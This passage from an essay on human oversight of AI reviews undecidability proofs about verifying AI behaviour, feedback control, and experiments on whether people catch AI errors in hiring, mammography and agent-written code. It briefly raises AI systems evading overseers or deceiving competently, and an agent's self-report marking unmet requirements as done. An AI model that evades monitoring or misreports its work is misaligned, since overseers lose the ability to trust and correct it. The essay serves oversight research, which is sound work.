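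Her argument is strongest where operators must act fast. She concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a caseworker may have hours to examine a file. Staff who still handle some cases without the model also keep more of their skill. But the points about attention and memory apply to anyone who spends most of the day confirming correct outputs. In one respect a caseworker is worse off than a plant operator, whose display can show the target value, because nothing on the caseworker's screen shows the correct decision.

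### What undecidability proves

Some pessimistic arguments are mathematical. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no procedure can certify safe behaviour for all possible inputs.

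The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved that no checker can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will not. The checker would be wrong about this program. Problems that no single procedure can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

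*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to harm. It considers a program that first runs some other computation and harms people only if that computation finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such programs are harmful could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved.

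These proofs show little about a particular AI system, because they rule out only a method that works for every program. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies only to arbitrary programs. Many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops will never delete a file.

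The proofs also assume that programs may run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. In principle, someone could test it on every possible input, but an input of only 300 bits can take 2³⁰⁰ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agents bring the original problem back because they run a model in a loop that may never end. A designer can limit the number of steps, but Pérez-Acle proves that even then, a checker that is always right must, for some programs, work for about as long as the program is allowed to run.

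These proofs use programs written specifically to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs and found that, among those whose behaviour he could determine, about 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action. Watching the first 128 steps was enough to catch all of them. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", although he notes that random programs do not show how deployed agents behave. An AI system that tried to evade its overseers would be closer to the programs in the proofs.

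Smart Check shows why undecidability is not the main problem for many overseers. The model always finished its computation, but its errors surprised the city. When a flag was wrong, it was because of a fact about the applicant that nobody could have found by analysing the code.

Melo and colleagues propose attaching a "judge" program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable one. Every output would then satisfy the judge, but this remedy has the same limit, because someone would first have to define what counts as wrong, and that definition would leave out errors nobody expected.

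However, an overseer doesn't have to certify a program in advance. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone who watches for a forbidden action will eventually catch every violation, even though no amount of watching proves that a program is safe. For example, a person can see an agent delete a database. Other rules are harder to police this way. If the agent must eventually answer every customer, an overseer who sees no reply can't tell whether the agent is slow or will never answer.

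### Correcting errors without predicting them

Control engineering offers a better reply to pessimists about oversight than disputing theorems does, because it shows that a system can correct errors without predicting them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting when someone will open a window. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heating. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, contrasts it with open-loop control, which acts without measuring the result. For example, a heater on a timer keeps the room comfortable only if someone has forecast the weather correctly.

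Human oversight can also work as feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes it in terms of sensors, which return information about the system, and actuators, which carry out corrections such as new software restrictions or an emergency shutdown. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop of monitoring, risk assessment, decision and intervention. In their example, a radiologist overrides a wrong output, a clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns, and a committee limits the system to certain groups of patients, all without having to predict the next error.

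*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives mathematical support for this idea. It studies a controller that adjusts after each round based on the losses it has observed. Over more rounds, the bound on the average loss approaches a chosen target. If losses are observed up to D rounds late, the delay adds a term to the bound proportional to D/(t + 1) after t rounds, which shrinks towards zero. Random errors in measuring the losses also average out.

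Systematic measurement errors may not average out. If each measurement can be wrong by up to σ in the same direction, the guarantee on average loss can be weaker by up to σ, however long the controller runs. Errors that overseers never recognise are systematic in this way, because the controller always records them as no loss. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it offers little to an individual applicant whose case went wrong.

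Feedback can replace prediction only if someone notices a deviation early and can correct it quickly and strongly enough. A thermostat measures the deviation directly, but overseers often cannot. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models an AI recommendation as the best action plus an error, and the supervisor sees only the sum. If the right risk score for an applicant is 0.40 and the model's error is 0.20, the caseworker sees 0.60 and has no direct way to tell how much of it is error.

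Delay can make a sensible correction cause new errors. Suppose a room is one degree too warm, and every minute a controller removes the whole deviation it reads. If the reading is current, the deviation is gone after one minute, but if the reading is a minute old, the deviation goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, and the room swings between too warm and too cold forever. Corrections half as strong would let the swings die out. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, who has lost his feel for when and how strongly to act, can make a plant swing in the same way.

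An overseer can prevent harm only if she notices the error, decides what to do and acts before the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose an agent sends ten wrong refunds a minute, and the overseer notices after three minutes and needs two more to stop it. By then it has sent 50. If the bank holds each refund for an hour, she can still cancel them all.

For industrial plants, Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown only if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues nobody should build the plant.

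In some uses of AI, people can check the output against something independent of the model while a mistake is still easy to undo. A shop that uses a model to forecast daily bread sales sees the actual sales that evening and can change the next order, so a bad forecast affects one day's bread. A programmer can run AI-written code against tests on a separate machine before releasing it, although the tests catch only the faults they trigger.

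Smart Check only partly met the condition. An investigation could reveal that a flag was wrong, but only after the applicant had been through it. When the model wrongly left an application unflagged, usually nobody investigated, so the mistake stayed hidden. Counting results by group exposed the bias against women but would hardly register a rare error. Feedback can therefore work for one kind of error and fail for another within the same system.

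*Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2024), an editorial on AI in the life sciences, argues that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, but that well-chosen interventions can still preserve safety.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how an overseer's ability to detect errors combines with her power to correct them. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Of these errors, 150 are of kinds that the provider foresaw and described to the overseer, and 50 are unexpected. She detects 80 percent of the foreseen errors but only 20 percent of the unexpected ones. Her interventions succeed for 90 percent of the errors she detects.

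The overseer detects 120 of the 150 foreseen errors and corrects 108, leaving 42. She detects 10 of the 50 unexpected errors and corrects 9, leaving 41. Her oversight reduces the total from 200 to 83, but the unexpected share rises from 25 percent to 49 percent because she corrects a much larger proportion of the foreseen errors.

A stop button that always worked would only reduce the number of unexpected errors left from 41 to 40. Doubling the detection rate for unexpected errors to 40 percent would reduce it to 32, even if one intervention in ten still failed. The overseer also can't work out the true error rate of 2 percent from her own records, which show 130 errors, or 1.3 percent of outputs.

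The result could improve over time if the unexpected errors repeat. Suppose all 50 are of the same kind and she has a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. On average, four will pass before she catches the first. If she recognises the pattern and reports it, that kind of error is no longer unexpected. If there are only five such errors, she has a 33 percent chance of missing them all. If she misses them because she doesn't know a particular fact, such as a change in municipal boundaries, she may miss every one, however often the error occurs.

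The example so far assumes that she never flags a correct output. If she instead has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, she flags 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs as wrong, in addition to the 130 real errors. About 21 percent of her 620 flags are then right, and only one in 62 concerns an unexpected error. If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, staff spend about 82 hours on correct outputs.

False alarms can also create new errors. If she replaces a correct output with a wrong one in 24 percent of her false alarms, she adds about 118 errors, enough to offset the 117 she corrected.

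Suppose a second reviewer with the same detection and false alarm rates also checks every output, and the office intervenes if either reviewer objects. If their mistakes are independent, detection rises from 80 to 96 percent for foreseen errors (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and from 20 to 36 percent for unexpected ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second reviewer changes nothing. The table ignores any new errors that false alarms might cause.

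| Arrangement | Foreseen errors left | Unexpected errors left | Total left | Unexpected share | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 42 | 41 | 83 | 49% | 490 |
| Two reviewers, independent mistakes | 20 | 34 | 54 | 62% | 956 |
| Two reviewers, same mistakes | 42 | 41 | 83 | 49% | 490 |

Even if the reviewers make mistakes independently, the second one removes only about seven more unexpected errors and nearly doubles the false alarms. The office could reduce the false alarms to about 25 by intervening only when both reviewers object, but it would then catch only 64 percent of the foreseen errors and 4 percent of the unexpected ones. About 112 errors would remain, more than with one reviewer.

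Real pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. They may overlook different foreseen errors because they get tired at different times, but miss the same unexpected errors because they read the same instructions and see the same screen. In that case, about 20 foreseen and 41 unexpected errors would remain, so two-thirds would be of kinds that nobody had told either reviewer to look for.

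## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

The detection rates in the example above, 80 percent for foreseen errors and 20 percent for unexpected ones, were assumptions. Researchers measure actual rates by giving people AI outputs, including some known to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones people reject or correct. The rate depends heavily on the error. In one study, programmers fixed a fault in a billing function 75 percent of the time and a fault in another function 8 percent of the time.

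### Professionals who knew that their AI was biased

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, half in Italy and half in Germany.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and picked one from each pair. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. The professionals in human resources earned more if the person they hired had solved more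 sums, and the bankers earned what their borrower had given back.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without help, 474 had a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. This bias was easy to see because the screen showed a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade, so a woman might have two minus signs beside her gender. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers also told the professionals which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

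The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but the centre's early summaries give different impressions of how often they followed either. Its EU Policy Lab wrote in *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it wrote that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed for fairness, which sounds as if they followed it often.

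In the full report, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, even when the AI gave its strongest advice, a two-grade difference between applicants. Choosing at random would give 50 percent. Both summaries are therefore accurate, because the professionals followed the two AIs equally but followed neither very much.

Even a weak influence on each choice can change the outcome for a group. Professionals without AI tended to favour Germans over Italians, and the generic AI made them even less likely to choose an Italian. German professionals still preferred German applicants when they used the fair AI, because they could override it as easily as the generic one.

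The results on gender are less clear. Without AI, the professionals favoured women, and this preference disappeared with the fair AI. The report's executive summary and the conference paper describe a new bias against women under the generic AI, but the report's detailed analysis describes a smaller bias against men overall and a bias against women among male professionals. The safest reading is that the generic AI pushed choices towards men but reversed the original preference only in some groups.

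The professionals would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Bankers got back about 109 units per loan without AI and 110 with the generic AI, but following that AI every time would have returned 120. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The figures fit that interpretation, but they may exaggerate how good the advice was, because the researchers had trained the AI on data from the same 528 applicants. The professionals who worked without AI also did no better than chance at picking applicants. They had no expertise in guessing who is good at sums, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad, whereas a loan officer who reviews real applications should have more.

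This experiment mainly tested fitting intentions, one of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. The professionals had the power to reject any recommendation and knew about the bias, but they lacked a strong reason to act on it. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An organisation that wants its overseers to correct a known bias may therefore have to tell them to do so.

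Human oversight also cannot rely on the overseers' own reports. The professionals rated the discriminatory AI just as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them it was not, and those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Unlike the Commission's experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) required participants to discover for themselves that something was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which classifies how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions.

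*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the experiment's design and results. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
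|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a news item from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

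The left-hand column shows how often the radiologists raised false alarms, because anyone who gives a wrong rating when the suggestion is right must have rejected a right suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20 percent of right suggestions and reached the correct rating on about 20 percent of wrong ones. They may have doubted other wrong suggestions and then picked a different wrong category, so their detection rate could be higher than 20 percent. Even so, they seem to have been hardly more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a right one. The very experienced group rejected about 18 percent of right suggestions and corrected 45.5 percent of wrong ones, so they clearly had some ability to tell the two apart.

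If these percentages apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 percent of them correctly and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70 percent, so on this measure, review by an inexperienced radiologist made the results worse and review by a very experienced one barely improved them.

When the system suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives their average degree of bias in these cases as 4, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the more experienced groups. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, so they may have deferred to the system because they knew their skills were limited.

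Two weaknesses in the experiment could affect the size of the effect. The researchers chose the suggestions instead of taking them from a working AI system, whose mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The results also compare mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so we can't tell how the same radiologists would have rated the mammograms with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion. If those images were harder to read, part of the fall in accuracy was not caused by the suggestions, but a fall from 80 percent to 20 is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

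Later radiology research has used real AI systems. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists assess mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, with the usual double reading and discussion. The radiologists did this once without AI and again at least six weeks later with a commercial system, and the researchers could check the answers against two years of follow-up. Using a commercial system made the advice realistic, but the mix of cases was not, because half of the women had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred or fewer in ordinary screening. The researchers wanted to know whether such a high rate changes how radiologists read mammograms, a question that applies to nearly every experiment in this field.

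### When a person and an AI do worse together

The bankers with AI and the inexperienced radiologists both did worse than the AI's advice alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern across many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. For each result, they compared a person working with an AI to either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

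On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered a small effect. People usually did better with the AI than alone, but adding a person did not usually improve on the AI's performance.

Human-AI combinations lost performance on decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand, but did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. Most overseers of high-risk AI systems review decisions, so their work is the type on which combinations lost performance.

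The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. A reviewer can make a more accurate AI's results worse by overriding correct outputs. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its ten errors. She improves the result only if she spoils fewer than five of the 90 right outputs, which means a false alarm rate below about 5.6 percent. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time working alone will often disagree with the AI when it is right, and unless she knows which of her disagreements to trust, she will introduce more errors than she corrects.

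The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. The losses occurred when people were worse at the task than the AI, which is now more often the case because AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

The findings do not show that oversight is useless, because they measure average performance, which usually counts every error equally, whereas oversight under the AI Act is meant to prevent harm. An overseer who prevents one wrongful arrest but adds ten trivial mistakes is still doing her job, even though she lowers the average. Many of the experiments also gave people advice to use as they liked, rather than asking them to supervise a system. But the average result is evidence against the claim that an overseer makes a system more accurate, at least in decision tasks.

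### Programmers checking an agent's code

Rating an image takes a single judgement, but a person who receives a finished piece of work from an AI agent has to decide how to check it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who used an AI coding agent. All of them knew at least basic Python programming.

Each participant did six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible defect for the third. Code with a visible defect failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one requirement in the task description. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered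 only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, or 39 percent. In the other 43, they handed in faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Laziness does not explain much of this, because in 65 of the 71 tasks participants did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what they did from logs and recordings, which makes it possible to locate all 43 misses:

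- in 6, the participant relied on the required checks alone;
- in 23, they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work;
- in 5, they tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered;
- in 5, they produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it;
- in 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never obtained evidence that could have revealed the problem. In the billing task, for example, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example didn't expose this, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. To think of that test, a participant had to suspect a problem with refunds.

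More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Unlike the inexperienced radiologists, the less skilled programmers were no less confident than the others. A coding agent can produce code that its user could not have written and cannot properly evaluate, and the user may feel safe anyway because the code passes checks.

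One self-report, participants' rating of how thoroughly they had checked, was somewhat informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. People seem to have some sense of when they have checked more carefully than usual, even if they can't tell whether it was enough. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither differed reliably between tasks in which participants found the defect and tasks in which they missed it.

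The study used short tasks and defects written by the researchers, so the 39 percent figure is weak evidence of how often professional developers miss faults in a large project. Detection rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so quoting any single rate could mislead, and a different choice of six defects could have made the average much higher or lower. The reasons people missed the defects probably generalize better than the rate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who could see an agent's steps and summaries also missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

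### When people do catch errors

People are much better at responding to errors when something alerts them. In the coding study, participants readily identified the visible defects, unsurprisingly, since a comment told them what was wrong and they could not move on until the checks passed. But this shows that people who missed most silent defects could deal with faulty code once something directed their attention to it. AI agents have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit error from one of their tools in 91 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent.

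Participants also improved between rounds, fixing 28 percent of the silent defects in the first and 51 percent in the second. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for which tasks came up. In the second round, participants chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had actually performed, so many learned that they had handed in faulty code without noticing. Practice may also have contributed, and the experiment cannot rule this out because no group completed both rounds without this feedback.

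For oversight, this is the most encouraging result in these experiments. It suggests that within about an hour or two, people can learn better where to look for errors if someone tells them what they missed. But overseers rarely get such feedback at work. A caseworker who approves a wrong decision, for example, usually hears about it only if the applicant appeals.

The extra alertness may also mostly fade after a single correct output. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

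Participants who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of this difference is a result of catching the defect rather than a cause, because participants who found it also had to fix it and test the new code. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so judging participants by how much they typed would have favored those who missed the defect.

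### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors because naturally occurring ones can be too rare to study. If an error affects one case in 2,000, like the one involving merged municipalities, a researcher would need about 60,000 reviewed cases to observe it 30 times. At 50 cases a day, that is 1,200 working days of review, and someone would have to know the correct answer for every case. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In the coding study, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and one-third contained a silent defect.

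Such high error rates probably make people look better at catching rare errors than they are, partly because a careful reviewer should adjust to how often the system fails. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 percent of wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7 percent of right ones. With 30 percent of suggestions wrong, about half of these changes would be improvements. If only 1 percent were wrong, the same behaviour would spoil about 39 right ratings for every wrong one it corrected, and accuracy would fall from 99 percent to 82. A sensible radiologist would notice that her objections were usually mistaken and object less, but she would then also miss more of the remaining errors.

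Alertness works in the same direction, because people who take part in an experiment on AI errors can guess that there will be some. One participant in the coding study said that after learning about a failure in the first round, they suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A caseworker who has seen 1,999 correct outputs has no such expectation, and Bainbridge's argument about attention suggests that she would struggle to keep checking even if she did. If one correct task really can weaken the effect of a visible failure, thousands of them should weaken it much more.

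The kind of error matters even more than the rate. Researchers can only plant errors that someone has thought of, and they usually make sure that participants could in principle find them. The refund defect, for example, broke a rule written in the task description, which participants could reopen at any time. In the experiment on hiring and lending, the researchers even announced the bias in advance. An error that nobody expected may leave no trace in anything the overseer sees. Because the planted errors were unexpected only for the participants, the detection rates are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value for errors that nobody expected.

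Other features of these experiments tend to make people catch fewer errors than they would in real work. Nothing bad happens if a participant misses a planted error, and one of the programmers admitted trying less hard because the tasks "felt low stakes". Real overseers know their own field and can often ask a colleague or look something up. The mammography experiment was designed to build up trust with ten correct suggestions, and the silent defects were designed to pass the automatic checks. Real systems also make absurd mistakes that anybody would notice. An experienced benefits officer with enough time may well catch more of the common errors in her own files than these results suggest.

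For rare, unexpected errors, though, these points seem weaker than the opposing ones. Higher stakes would mainly increase effort, and in the coding study only 6 of the 43 misses came from people who made no effort beyond the required checks. Most came from people who checked but did not know what to look for. More effort would have helped some of them find the right test by luck or persistence, but a person with no reason to suspect refunds can work hard without ever testing one. Knowledge of the field helps more if the error belongs to that field. A caseworker who happens to know about the merged municipality would be helped by that knowledge, but it would not help with an error caused by how the software stores dates.

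Laboratory detection rates could therefore overstate or understate how often people catch frequent errors of a known kind in practice, and a deployer would have to measure its own rate. For rare errors that nobody has described, the laboratory rates are probably too high, but no experiment yet shows by how much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the related criticism that oversight research consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies with "mostly artificial verification tasks", while research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces has only begun.

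Comparisons within an experiment are safer to generalise than the rates themselves. Wrong suggestions made all three groups of radiologists less likely to give the correct rating, and the least experienced group was affected most. Programmers who missed a defect were as confident as those who found it. There is no reason to expect either effect to disappear when errors are rarer or stranger, so a deployer should not treat an overseer's confidence or approval as evidence that an output is right.

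## Tests and proposals for making oversight work better

Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect never obtained any evidence of it. An obvious remedy is to give overseers more information, such as the system's reasons, its confidence or a record of its actions. An organisation can also have another program do part of the checking, or restrict the system so that missed errors do less harm. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but others are only proposals. Many of them work best on errors that somebody has already described, so their value against unexpected errors needs to be examined separately.

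### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation shows the overseer which features contributed most to an output. If a benefits model gives an applicant a high risk score mainly because of a low declared income, the caseworker can check the income. This helps when the error is in a feature the explanation shows and the caseworker can find the correct value.

Trials of explanations for AI advice have had mixed results. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from advice on X-rays that came with an explanation, when the advice was correct. They also cite a personnel selection task in which explanations did not reduce the damage done by incorrect advice. The personnel result matters more for oversight because overseers most need help when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations guarantee neither real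 understanding nor reliable intervention.

Explanations are likely to be weakest for unexpected errors because they draw on the same model and input as the output. If the model has no information about merged municipalities, its explanation will list income, address and household size, all of which look plausible. The caseworker may then trust the wrong score more than she would have without the explanation.

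An organisation can use confidence scores to decide which outputs need human review, for example by sending the least confident ones to staff and accepting the rest. The amount of review needed depends on more than the system's accuracy. In the READY study, two systems of nearly equal accuracy needed people to review 39.2 percent and 29.6 percent of cases to reach the same reliability, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Such a gap can arise when one system gives low confidence to most of its errors and the other gives high confidence to many of them. The lower workload is a benefit only if reviewers correct the errors they receive.

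Sorting cases by confidence catches errors only when the model's confidence score is low. A model can give a wrong output a high score, especially when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and the office would then accept that output without review. An office that relies on confidence scores should therefore also review a random sample of the high-confidence outputs.

### Displays of an agent's actions

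An agent's explanation is often a record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web.

In the first study, the display listed every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed this, and they did not reach the correct answer either. Many participants found the record too long and repetitive.

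The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements combined with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

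Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it emphasizes the plan, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a price wrong. The more detail a summary leaves out, the more readers have to judge the answer by the plan alone.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and compared this display with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. The new display reduced the average time they took to recognise a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, but the published averages imply that this gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, and they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

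The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 for the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A plausible cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account and showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

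The list of assumptions seems more useful for errors nobody foresaw, because it can show choices that the user never thought to specify. For example, the agent had assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. In the first study, before the list existed, only two participants noticed this assumption. But the researchers wrote the list by hand, and an agent writing its own list could leave out the assumption that mattered.

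### Opposing arguments and further research

Overseers might also do better if they examine an answer more actively. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with people who knew little about the subject. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", without describing its mistakes. Overseers are in the same position when errors are unexpected.

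In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned an OpenAI language model, and then gave a final answer. The model's own answer was right for three of each participant's four questions. Half of the participants also read an argument the model had written for each option before the conversation.

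The participants' final answers were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, which was right 75 percent. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

Opposing arguments are a promising way to catch unexpected errors because nobody has to know in advance what kind of mistake the model will make. But these questions came with two options, one of which was right. For a risk score or a long report, someone would first have to think of the right alternative.

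Each participant faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 still gave the right final answer. In 20 of those cases, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants reached the answer by drawing out contradictions or combining pieces of information. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

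The second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written.

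Participants who received the lists were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, even in the later group, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may become surer of the conclusion. For example, a caseworker who confirms an applicant's income, address and name may become more certain of a wrong refusal.

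Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73 percent of the time on average. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored close to chance. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that it would be useful for an office to have staff decide some cases without seeing the system's output, then investigate every case where the two disagree. This could expose any kind of error, as long as the staff know or can find the information the system lacks.

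A quick guess before seeing the output is probably not enough. Participants in the main study made such a guess, and their research still increased their confidence in wrong answers. Blind review would require staff to do the whole job independently, so most offices could do it only for a sample of outputs.

### A classifier in place of a person

Some companies now use an AI system to do the checking. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier allows or blocks each action that could do real damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the product.

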